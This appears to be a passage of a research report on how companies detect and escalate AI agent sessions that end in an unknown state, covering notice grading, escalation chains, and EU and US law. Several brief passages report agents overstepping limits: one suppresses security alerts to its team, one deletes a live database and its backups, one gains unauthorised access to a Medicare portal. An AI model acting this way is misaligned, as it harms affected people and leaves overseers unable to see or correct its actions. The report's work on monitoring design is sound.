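**Can someone reverse the side effect?** A program can restore a file from a saved version, but recovering a payment to a supplier requires the supplier's cooperation, and nobody can undo an email that a customer has read.

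**Is harm growing while nobody acts?** This question matters most for deciding how soon to notify someone, because waking a person at 3 a.m. about harm that is already complete achieves little. Harm also counts as growing when time to fix it is running out. If the bank can cancel a duplicate payment until 18:00, a notice read after that is much less useful.

**Who outside the organisation is affected?** Suppliers and customers can't see the company's records, so they may not know anything is wrong. They also had no say in whether the company used an agent.

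The monitor pages someone if harm is growing and the side effect is either hard to reverse or affects outsiders. If the effect is easy to reverse, no harm is growing and nobody outside is affected, it just makes a log entry. Everything else goes into the queue. If the monitor can't determine one of these conditions, it uses the worse answer.

| What the agent may have been doing | Easy to reverse? | Harm growing? | Outsiders affected? | Result |
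|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying an internal folder that keeps old versions | Yes | No | No | Log entry |
| Adding duplicate rows to an internal report, and the monitor can't stop it | Yes | Yes | No | Queued notice |
| Paying an invoice that is due in three weeks | No | No | Yes | Queued notice |
| Paying an invoice twice, at a bank that can cancel until 18:00 today | No | Yes | Yes | Page |
| Deleting internal records that have no backup, and the monitor can't stop it | No | Yes | No | Page |

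The company should decide in advance, for each type of action, whether a person needs to review the session and how soon, so that the application can't suppress a notice by rating a session as harmless. The monitor can then apply these decisions using the session's permissions and last logged action.

Grades also need to change over time. An invoice that can wait in the queue on Monday may be urgent by Friday, so the monitor should escalate the notice to a page if a deadline will pass before anyone is due to read the queue.

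No experiment has tested this proposed rule. It sends harm that is internal, reversible and growing to the queue, where it could become expensive over a long weekend. Having the monitor always page someone when the estimated cost exceeds a set limit would fix most of this problem.

### Recording every session without interrupting anyone

Under Sato's principle, an agent can't opt out of notification and an application can't suppress it. The company can follow this principle without paging someone for every lost session. The monitor must open a record for each unknown session, and only evidence can close it, such as the bank's confirmation or a decision by a named person. Jarmak similarly proposes that all work a system accepts must reach a final state or remain visibly pending.

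Records take up almost no storage, so they don't need to be filtered as strictly as pages to operators. They also help operators spot trends. If the number of harmless lost sessions rises from four a week to forty, something has probably broken, even though no single session justified a notice.

However, a log entry informs no one until someone reads it, so the operator should choose which types of session get only a log entry. These should not include sessions that can move money.

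### Why the agent's confidence is a weak trigger

Published escalation rules mostly concern whether an agent should ask a person before acting. Under Roitman's rule, a decision goes to a person if the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has the agent escalate if a rule forbids the action, the action is irreversible, or the agent is unsure whether the action is allowed.

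Irreversibility and cost also matter for a lost session. But both of these rules call for escalation if any one condition holds, so using them for paging would wake someone for every lost payment, even one for an invoice due in three weeks. The proposed rule therefore also requires that the harm be growing.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, comes closer to the problem of unknown sessions because it lists incomplete audit evidence among the reasons for a system to block an action, quarantine it or escalate. But it mainly covers control before an action takes effect, such as holding a $75,000 payment for approval, and blocking the payment no longer helps once the bank has the instruction.

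An agent's confidence is much less useful after its session is lost. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that meets conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining, and a coordinating program then escalates to a person, but a crashed agent can't declare anything. A confidence score saved before the crash doesn't help much either. For example, 99% confidence that an invoice is genuine doesn't show whether the network delivered the agent's payment instruction.

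Even live agents judge their own accuracy poorly. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) starts from a cost comparison. If asking a person costs *c*, acting wrongly costs *w*, and the agent is right with probability *p*, then acting costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*w*. With the costs assumed earlier (10 euros for asking the bank, 300 for a missed payment and 900 for a duplicate), the agent should be at least 96.7% sure that the bank has paid before it leaves the matter alone, and at least 98.9% sure that the bank has not paid before it sends another instruction.

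The researchers tested eight models on four main tasks based on real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They first told each model how accurate a simple prediction method was on similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would hand over half its decisions. The estimates ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 90% for four other models, including two so cautious that the estimate exceeded 100%. Model size and family did not predict the result.

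The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked for help. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some judgements about toxic comments.

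Training helped a great deal. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to calculate the costs made almost perfect decisions when given the accuracy figure, but without it the model began making one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The models are not the newest and made yes-or-no predictions instead of carrying out long tasks, so current agents may be better calibrated. Better calibration still wouldn't help much with a lost session, because the missing fact is on the bank's side.

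### How automatic checks change the numbers

Suppose 60 of the invoice company's 2,000 daily sessions end in an unknown state, and 3 of those 60 are harmful. All figures in this example are assumptions. Precision, the share of notices that concern a real problem, would be 5% if the company sent a notice for all 60. If automatic checks correctly settle 42 of the harmless sessions, 18 sessions remain and precision rises to about 17%.

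| | Cases left for a person each day | Harmful cases among them | Precision | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic checks | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| Checks settle 42 and miss nothing | 18 | 3 | about 17% | 0 |
| Checks settle 42 but wrongly clear 10% of harmful cases | 18 | 2.7 | 15% | 0.3 a day |

In the last row, the company misses about one harmful case every three days, or about 110 a year. This is hard to see from the precision figures, since 15% is close to 17%. The company should therefore track the harmful cases its checks miss as well as the number of notices they prevent.

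At 10 euros for each enquiry, the checks save 420 euros a day. If each missed case costs 900 euros, the misses cost 270 euros a day, so the checks still save money overall. They would stop doing so if they missed more than about 16% of harmful cases. This comparison is rough, because a single large payment could change the result and people miss cases too.

Most errors of this kind would probably come from weak matching, such as the monitor treating any payment of the right amount to the right supplier as proof. Requiring an exact reference match would settle fewer cases. If it settled 30 and missed nothing, people would have 30 cases to examine, at a precision of 10%. Exact matching is probably the better choice for large payments.

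Grading then concentrates the harmful cases among the pages. If the rule pages someone for 4 of the 18 remaining sessions, including 2 of the 3 harmful ones, half of the pages concern a real problem, compared with 1 in 14 of the sessions left in the queue. Someone still has to read the queue because it contains the third harmful session.

### What aviation does about missing aircraft

Air traffic control has a long-established system for acting on missing information. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, defines three emergency phases. In the uncertainty phase, the safety of an aircraft and the people on board is uncertain. In the alert phase, there is apprehension about their safety, and in the distress phase, there is reasonable certainty that they are in serious danger.

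The phases have time limits, which SKYbrary's *Alerting Service*, part of an aviation safety reference site, sets out. Controllers must notify a rescue coordination centre that the uncertainty phase has begun in either of two situations:

- They have heard nothing for 30 minutes after a message was due, or after their first failed attempt to make contact, whichever is earlier.
- The aircraft has not arrived within 30 minutes of its estimated time, counting from the later of the last estimate given to controllers and their own. This does not apply if there is no doubt that everyone is safe.

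The alert phase follows if further calls and enquiries produce no news. It can begin much sooner under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Emergency Services* if an aircraft cleared to land doesn't do so within five minutes of the expected time and controllers can't re-establish contact. The FAA's *Emergencies* also tells controllers to act immediately, without waiting the full 30 minutes, if they have reason to believe an aircraft is overdue.

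Several parts of this system suit agent sessions. Silence past a set time is enough to create the controllers' duty, even without evidence of a crash. Failed enquiries raise the level of concern, and an unanswered query to the bank should likewise bring a lost session closer to being referred to a person. The five-minute limit suggests that the permitted silence should depend on what was happening. The limit should be shorter for an agent that goes quiet just after sending a payment instruction than for one that goes quiet while reading an invoice.

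The comparison with aviation fails in other ways. A flight has an expected arrival time, but there may be no reliable estimate of when an agent's task will finish. Retrying a payment can create a duplicate, a risk that searching for an aircraft doesn't carry. Aviation justifies many false alarms because lives are at stake, whereas most of the invoice company's 60 daily cases turn out to be harmless.

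The time limits don't carry over either. Jarmak cites a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a live database in nine seconds, using a credential that also gave it access to the backups. A half-hour rule wouldn't have helped, and paging an operator probably wouldn't have either. To prevent harm that fast, the company has to limit the agent's access before the session starts.

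## Checking what laws and official guidance require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the AI laws of California and New York expressly require anyone to tell an operator that a session has ended in an unknown state. The closest duty now in force comes from the EU's rules for financial firms, which require automatic alerts to the staff who handle computer incidents. The AI Act's rules on human oversight will imply a similar duty for some systems, but not before December 2027. Official guidance in the United States and Singapore only recommends monitoring.

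Most legal duties require companies to report incidents to regulators, not to notify their own staff. These duties still give a company a reason to tell staff about lost sessions, because it can't report incidents that nobody there knows about. But the duty to report usually begins only when someone has found harm or a serious risk of it.

### Oversight and logging under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules on using AI cover high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency calls, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. A company that runs an agent for its own business is usually the deployer. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list,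 so the invoice company would have none of these duties.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay covers Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Article 73, on serious incidents, is in another chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

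Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and to stop the system. If an agent that sorts emergency calls disappears just after deciding to send an ambulance, the person on duty can't deal with the problem unless something brings it to their attention. This is a good argument that Article 14 implies a notice, but a screen that staff watch throughout their shift might also satisfy the article. So even if the Human Escalation Mechanism implements Article 14, as Sato claims, that doesn't make such a mechanism compulsory.

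Companies may struggle to provide even that much oversight. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the monitoring systems regulators take for granted aren't yet mature, partly because the records of an agent's work are spread among companies that don't share them. They cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

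Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, must record the start and end time of each use. For other systems, a missing end record doesn't by itself breach the article. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These rules preserve evidence for reconciliation, but they don't require anyone to read the log promptly after a session disappears.

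Article 26 comes closer to requiring a notice. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a person to review every session that loses contact, a deployer that ignored lost sessions would breach the article. A provider can therefore use its instructions to make notification part of the deployer's duty to monitor, although Article 26 doesn't require it to do so.

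### When a lost session becomes a serious incident

The AI Act also requires companies to pass on information about risks and incidents:

| What has happened | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployer tells the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspends use | Without undue delay |
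| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer tells the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| A serious incident has occurred, with no shorter limit below | Provider tells the authority | As soon as a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness |
| A person has died | Provider tells the authority | As soon as a causal link is established or suspected, and within 10 days of awareness |
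| Critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption, or there is a widespread infringement | Provider tells the authority | Immediately, and within 2 days of awareness |

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An unknown outcome doesn't meet this definition unless one of these harms has occurred.

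In the ambulance example, if a patient died and the log doesn't show whether the agent sent the request, the provider must report once it suspects a link between the lost session and the death. It can't wait for proof, but it can send an incomplete report first. If nobody knows whether the patient was harmed, the provider hasn't yet identified a serious incident and the reporting period hasn't started.

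This creates an incentive not to investigate lost sessions, since a company that doesn't investigate may never become aware of an incident it would have to report. The duty to monitor under Article 26 is the main check on that. An internal notice can prompt someone to investigate, but the Act sets no deadline for sending one to the deployer's own staff.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a related duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty also applies only when harm occurs, and it falls on the provider, which may never see a customer's lost session.

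### EU rules that already apply to banks and personal data

The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 10 requires them to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, with alert thresholds and automatic alerts for the staff responsible for incident response. The article covers a firm's computer systems generally, so it applies whether or not the AI Act would class an agent as high-risk.

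For lost sessions, this duty is only implied. A bank chooses its own thresholds, and Article 10 doesn't mention a missing end record or an unanswered payment instruction. But a bank would find it hard to defend a threshold that excluded cases where its own agent vanished while moving customers' money. The invoice company isn't a financial firm, so the Act doesn't apply to it, even though its bank must comply.

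The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require an outside supplier to notify the operator. Suppose the operator hires a firm to run an agent on its customer records, and a session disappears after starting a deletion. If the firm becomes aware of a personal data breach, which can include accidental loss of data, it must tell the operator without undue delay. The operator then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. European regulators treat a company as aware when it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. A lost session is a reason to check the records, but it doesn't start the 72 hours by itself.

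### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

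The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
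- deception by a model against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

"Loss of control" counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so losing contact with a session is not enough by itself. Deception can count before any harm occurs, but the developer needs evidence of what the model did, which is often missing when a session ends in an unknown state. Large developers must also publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This implies some internal detection, but not a notice for every lost payment.

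New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a much shorter deadline. When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office described a duty to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law's terms close to California's.

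Both deadlines start when the developer reaches a conclusion about what happened, so a session that remains unexplained starts neither. New York's shorter limit gives a developer more reason to investigate quickly once it suspects an incident. Neither law applies to the invoice company, which uses a model but doesn't train one.

Congress is considering another 72-hour limit in S. 5601, which would apply to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers when a security incident poses an acute national security risk. The Vanguard USA reports that the bill is still with a Senate committee.

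### The US practices of October 2026

The most relevant US guidance on agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, on 16 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The ten practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although they may also apply to deployers.

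NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. Losing contact isn't an action by the agent, so an unknown outcome alone doesn't qualify. If the bank made the payment the company had asked for, there was no control incident, even if the confirmation never arrived. The agencies give an unauthorised financial transaction as one example of a control incident. They also define a near-miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Losing contact with an agent that still holds a working bank credential might count as a near-miss, depending on what the agent could do with the credential.

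For alerts, the practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, partly in real time. They also recommend preventing agents from interfering with monitors and logs, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had suppressed automatic alerts to its security team on the messaging service Slack, The Vanguard USA reports, citing The Verge. The agent justified this with an earlier instruction not to send the team Slack messages. An agent can therefore block a notice without crashing or acting against its instructions as it understands them.

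The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that organisations should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, as well as for unintended activity. This is the recommendation closest to the problem of silent sessions, because organisations would act when they can no longer see what an agent is doing, without first needing evidence of harm. However, shutting down the invoice agent wouldn't establish whether the bank had paid.

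Under the practices, senior leadership decides whether to start or resume training, testing or deployment, and people verify key facts during an investigation. The practices also recommend severity scores and a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios. An operator could make a lost session one of those scenarios and name the person to notify. But The National Law Review's summary of all ten practices doesn't specify the order in which to contact people, a time limit for replies or a default action if nobody replies.

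TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the list of things to monitor omits accounts and access tokens, through which deployed agents act. The writer is an executive at Mitiga, which sells security services, so he has an interest in the matter, but the criticism is sound for lost sessions. A record of which credential was used to send a payment instruction is evidence that doesn't come from the agent itself.

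### Further guidance and Singapore's framework

NIST may later cover malfunctions more directly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned update to NIST's main incident-response guide, which may include a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST (2026) had already recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems in use. The NSA and agencies in several other countries have issued separate recommendations for organisations that use agents, which they also encourage but do not require organisations to adopt.

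Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit agents' access, keep people accountable and monitor agents after deployment, with alerts and human intervention suited to the risk. An operator could reasonably apply that advice to sessions that end in an unknown state, but the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't create a legal duty to notify anyone.

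With so few legal duties, a company that buys an agent service needs to require the notice in its contract. Participants in a NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The invoice company's contract should cover lost contact as well as "incidents", because a vendor could reasonably argue that a session with no known harm wasn't an incident.

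### The Medicare portal and notice to affected parties

Telling the operator doesn't ensure that the people affected find out. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance payments. The outcome of that session wasn't unknown, but the case shows how long it can take for an operator to inform those affected.

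OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar puts that at 84 days after the breach, which dates the breach to about 18 June. OpenAI therefore took roughly 44 to 74 days to learn of the access, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A faster internal alert could have shortened only the first delay.

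NIST, NSA and CISA recommend notifying parties whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. They also recommend giving affected third parties a way to report problems. The invoice company needs one too, because a supplier may know before the company does whether a payment arrived. Its accounts staff should pass a supplier's call about a missing or duplicate payment to whoever is resolving the lost session.

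## Building the escalation chain

An escalation chain is an ordered list of people whom a system notifies in turn until one of them answers. A company that builds one has to decide the order, how long each person has to respond, what counts as an answer, and what the system does if nobody answers. These choices matter most for pages, which lose their value if nobody answers in time.

The simplest escalation chain has one person and no way to interrupt them. *When to Page the Human* (Bob, 2026) describes such a chain at a cloud service called gptme-cloud, where Bob, an AI agent, handles incidents. Bob recorded its escalations in a ledger, which stayed unread until Erik, the human responsible, opened his laptop. Bob considers that acceptable while the service has no real customers, but not when a customer can't log in at two in the morning.

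### Who should come first

The main candidates are the person who started the session, the on-call operator, the owner of the affected system, and the security staff. The on-call operator is whoever has agreed to answer urgent alerts during the current shift. At the invoice company, the candidates compare like this:

| Candidate | Knowledge | Authority | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who started the session | Knows the supplier and what the task was for | Often can't stop the agent or cancel a payment | Office hours |
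| On-call operator | Knows how agents fail and where the logs are | Can stop the agent and withdraw its access | Day and night, by rota |
| Head of payments, who owns the affected system | Knows what the bank can still reverse | Can cancel a payment or accept a loss | Office hours, perhaps by phone at night |
| Security staff | Can recognise an attack or a misused credential | Can cut off credentials across the company | Day and night in large companies, often not in small ones |

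Availability should decide who gets a page first. An on-call operator who has never heard of the supplier can still answer at 3 a.m., stop the agent and read the session's record. The head of payments should be second, because the decision left once the agent has stopped is usually about money. During office hours, a queued notice should go first to the clerk, who can probably settle the matter fastest.

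Security staff are more useful outside the regular escalation chain. The monitor should contact them at the same time as the on-call operator if something suggests misuse, such as a lost agent's credential appearing at an unfamiliar network address. If they were in every chain, most of their alerts would be about dropped connections. The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) also varies the chain by type of problem. For example, Sato sends evidence of a probable legal violation to a compliance officer and legal counsel.

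Teams that run online services commonly have a primary and a secondary on-call person and change them every week or so. The escalation chain therefore lists roles instead of named people, and the rota shows who currently fills each role. If the primary doesn't acknowledge an alert within a few minutes, the paging software contacts the secondary and then a manager. It may try a phone notification first, then a text message, then a call.

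HEM lists named people whom the company has registered in advance. The governing component accepts a decision only if someone on the list for that event has cryptographically signed it. This prevents a stranger from closing a notice, but it also shuts out an unregistered colleague who covers a night shift at the last minute. The company would have to update the register whenever the rota changes and check that each person has their signing key with them. Sato also advises listing only people who have explicitly accepted responsibility for responding in time, so a clerk shouldn't be in the chain just because her name is on the session.

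### What counts as an acknowledgement

An acknowledgement should mean that a person has received the notice and taken responsibility for it. Delivery confirmations and "read" marks should not stop the chain, because a phone can confirm delivery while its owner is asleep, and someone may have only glanced at a message marked "read".

In HEM, the component treats a notice as delivered once the delivery channel confirms it. The permitted channels include email, so a mail server's confirmation would probably be enough. The chain continues after delivery until there is a decision. The draft has no reply that just means "I'm dealing with it". The closest is a deferral, in which the person asks for more time and gives a reason.

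Each person can defer once per event, for no longer than their original time limit. An operator with a 15-minute limit can therefore hold the notice for at most 30 minutes. If the bank takes 40 minutes to answer, the notice goes to the next person in the chain while the operator is still on the phone. The component should send a reminder when a fifth of the extended time remains.

Ordinary paging software often stops escalating as soon as someone acknowledges the page, but a person can press the button half awake and go back to sleep. The company can guard against this by making the acknowledgement expire, so that escalation resumes if the person records no progress within, say, 20 minutes.

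The record should also show who answered on whose behalf. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), an intentionally incomplete individual draft, separates the participant who is responsible from the person who acted. If the head of payments asks a deputy to reply, the log should name both, because the company may later need to know who made the decision and who had the authority to make it.

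### How HEM passes a notice along

HEM is still an individual draft. Sato dated the first version 10 May 2026, and version 05, dated 30 June, is the sixth in about seven weeks. Version 05 keeps the timeout rules of version 04 but adds new ways for a person's time to end early. The design draws on experience with chains for travellers who couldn't be reached in a booking system, although the draft gives no figures on how often people answered.

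Because HEM has no trigger for a lost connection, the invoice company would first have to add one. The chain would then work as follows:

1. The component sends the notice to the first person and logs the attempt. That person's clock starts on delivery, or at the attempt if nothing confirms delivery.
2. If delivery fails, the component contacts the next person without waiting for the time limit.
3. If the limit passes without a valid decision, the component takes the action that the designer chose in advance. Normally it contacts the next person, who must receive the notice within 30 seconds.
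4. If the last person's time runs out too, the component takes a separately chosen final action.

Each time limit must be at least 60 seconds, and the component must reject any configuration that sets a shorter one. With three people, the shortest permitted chain therefore lasts up to four minutes, including two handovers. A minute is enough for someone already at a screen to press a button, but not for someone to wake up, log in and find out whether a payment went through. The company should therefore treat 60 seconds as a technical minimum, not a sensible setting.

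### How long the chain can take

Suppose the on-call operator has 15 minutes, the head of payments has 15 and the finance director has 30. The latest possible times, in minutes and seconds after the first notice, are:

| Person | Receives notice, no deferrals | Time runs out, no deferrals | Receives notice, full deferrals | Time runs out, full deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call operator | 0:00 | 15:00 | 0:00 | 30:00 |
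| Head of payments | 15:30 | 30:30 | 30:30 | 60:30 |
| Finance director | 31:00 | 61:00 | 61:00 | 121:00 |

The chain runs out after at most 61 minutes, or 121 if everyone defers for the full time allowed. Even the 121-minute limit can be exceeded if another monitored condition arises on the same object during the wait, because HEM adds it to the existing notice and designers can attach extra time to such additions. Sato sets no limit on how many additions can accumulate.

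Version 05 can also shorten the wait. If a person is silent for five minutes, the default interval, the component sends a prompt asking whether they still intend to respond. After a third unanswered prompt, it must treat that person's time as over. If prompts go out every five minutes, the finance director's half hour shrinks to 15 to 20 minutes, depending on how long the software waits after the third prompt, which the draft doesn't specify. With the shortest permitted interval, one minute, the director would have only three or four minutes. A designer who thinks the interval only controls reminders could cut most of the time limit by accident.

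The company should set the chain's time limits by working backwards from the deadline. If it sends a page at 17:10 about a payment that the bank can cancel until 18:00, the 61-minute chain ends at 18:11. The finance director, notified at 17:41, would have 30 minutes to respond, but the bank's cut-off would pass after 19. Limits of 10, 10 and 20 minutes would end the chain by 17:51 and leave nine minutes to cancel the payment.

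Another option is to page all three people at once, but this interrupts three people per alert. Contacting them in turn interrupts an average of 1.24 if each has an 80% chance of answering within their limit. Simultaneous pages also let each person assume that someone else is dealing with the alert. They make sense when there is too little time to contact people in turn, provided that the first person to acknowledge the alert becomes responsible for it and the others can see this.

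### The chance that nobody answers

If each of the three people in the escalation chain answers with probability 0.8, independently of the others, nobody answers in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. But all three alerts may go through the same messaging service. If that service is down 2% of the time, the figure rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.008, or about 2.8%, mostly because of the outages.

Time of day matters even more. Suppose each person answers with probability 0.95 for 16 hours of the day and 0.5 for the eight hours at night. The average is still 0.8, but everyone is hard to reach at the same time, so 12.5% of night pages go unanswered. If pages arrive evenly around the clock, 4.2% of all pages go unanswered.

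| Situation | Nobody answers | Unanswered pages a year, at four pages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, independent | 0.8% | about 12 |
| Three people sharing a service that is down 2% of the time | 2.8% | about 41 |
| Four people sharing that service | 2.2% | about 31 |
| Three people, with a second, independent service equally reliable | 0.84% | about 12 |
| Three people, much harder to reach at night, no outages | 4.2% | about 61 |

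All these probabilities are assumptions, and the company should replace them with figures from its own records. The comparison between the remedies probably holds more widely. Adding a fourth person helps little when the problem is a shared outage, while a second channel, such as an ordinary phone call, removes nearly all the added risk. At night, the best remedy is probably someone who is awake and paid to answer, perhaps in another time zone.

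HEM's rule about failed deliveries works badly during a shared outage. If the messaging service reports failure, the component skips the on-call operator and the head of payments within seconds, even if the service recovers two minutes later. The draft is unclear about what happens if delivery to the last person also fails, because it defines exhaustion as everyone having timed out. If the service fails without reporting it, the timeouts run as usual and nobody is informed for 61 minutes. The company should therefore try a second channel before it counts a delivery as failed.

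### Choosing the default action

HEM requires designers to choose in advance what happens if a person doesn't respond, rather than leaving the choice to the component when time runs out. This suits a mandatory notice. When one person's time expires, the component can contact the next person, suspend the object, terminate the session or approve the agent's action automatically. After the last person, it can only suspend or terminate, and it suspends if the designer chose neither.

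Sato describes failing to respond as implicitly delegating the decision to the default. In practice, whoever configures the default decides for people who are asleep, so everyone in the chain should know what will happen if they don't respond.

Automatic approval has several limits:

- The component must check the action against the access policy first. If the policy forbids it, the component suspends the object instead.
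- Designers can't enable automatic approval for changes that they have classed as high-value, and the component must refuse to load a configuration that tries.
- It can't apply where a policy sent the action to a person in the first place.
- Operators should not allow it for systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

These limits leave gaps. The designer decides what counts as high-value, so a company that forgets to mark payments as high-value loses the protection. The draft also doesn't clearly exclude cases in which the agent itself asked for help because it was unsure. And it allows automatic approval as a response to one person's silence, so under its wording an action could go ahead after the first person's 15 minutes, before anyone contacts the second. Automatic approval is the wrong tool for a lost session because it could send the payment again.

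Refusing an action by default works only if the action hasn't happened yet. For example, Sill is a service that checks payments requested by agents. According to its documentation, *Human in the loop*, Sill holds a doubtful payment for a human reviewer, and if the reviewer doesn't respond in time, it records a rejection and makes no charge.

The options for a lost session are to suspend it, terminate it or let it continue, and any of the three can be the worst choice.

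Suspending an agent is worst when it holds something that others need and that will soon lose its value. Suppose an agent has reserved the last 40 seats for tonight's concert while it arranges a group booking. Suspending it keeps the seats reserved and empty. Terminating it would release them, and leaving it running might let it complete the sale.

Termination does the most damage when the session holds information that exists nowhere else. An agent moving customer records between two systems might keep its list of completed transfers only in working memory. If the company ended the process, someone would have to compare thousands of records to reconstruct the list. In HEM, termination also revokes the agent's credential. If the session was the only active one in a larger job, termination starts revoking the authority for the whole job as well.

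Letting the agent continue is worst when it repeats a harmful action. An agent that makes one duplicate invoice payment a minute would make 480 in an eight-hour night.

The invoice company can treat the agent and the invoice differently, ending the agent's access while keeping the invoice locked. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists a wider set of responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. "Narrow" would suit an agent that is still running, because the company could withdraw its permission to pay but let it keep reading records. Tallam's measurements cover only the software that makes these decisions, not a full system with live agents, so they don't show which response works best.

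The system should keep trying to reach a person after it takes a default action. In HEM, a session stays suspended until someone resolves it by hand, so it could go unnoticed like the entries in Bob's ledger. The invoice company should restart the chain at the next shift change and keep the case in the queue until then.

It should also keep a notice about an unknown outcome open when the larger job behind the session is cancelled, because cancelling the job doesn't show whether the bank paid the supplier. This departs from HEM, under which the component must terminate the session, withdraw the outstanding notices and inform their recipients if the job is suspended, abandoned or failed during the wait. HEM's rule makes sense for approval requests, because nobody needs to approve a step in a cancelled project.

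### Changes to the invoice during the wait

Sato's two drafts set conflicting rules for what other agents can do while a person is deciding, and a component can't follow both. HEM version 04 forbids any change to the state of the object in question, whichever agent requests it. Sato's Agent Execution Protocol (AEP), version 02, limits the pause to one session and expressly allows other authorised agents to keep changing the same object. HEM version 05, which has the same date as that version of AEP, keeps the complete ban, so the conflict remains.

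Suppose one session asks for permission to pay an invoice, and the on-call operator receives a summary listing the invoice as unpaid. Under AEP, a second session with the right permissions could pay the invoice ten minutes later. If the operator then approves the first request based on the old summary, the supplier may receive the money twice. HEM checks the access policy again after an approval, but this prevents the second payment only if the policy forbids paying an invoice that is already paid.

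HEM's ban avoids this problem but causes delay. With the limits above, the invoice could stay frozen for 121 minutes, or much longer if the chain ends in suspension. The monitor can keep reading the record and querying the bank, but even if the bank confirms the payment, no program can mark the invoice as paid until the escalation ends.

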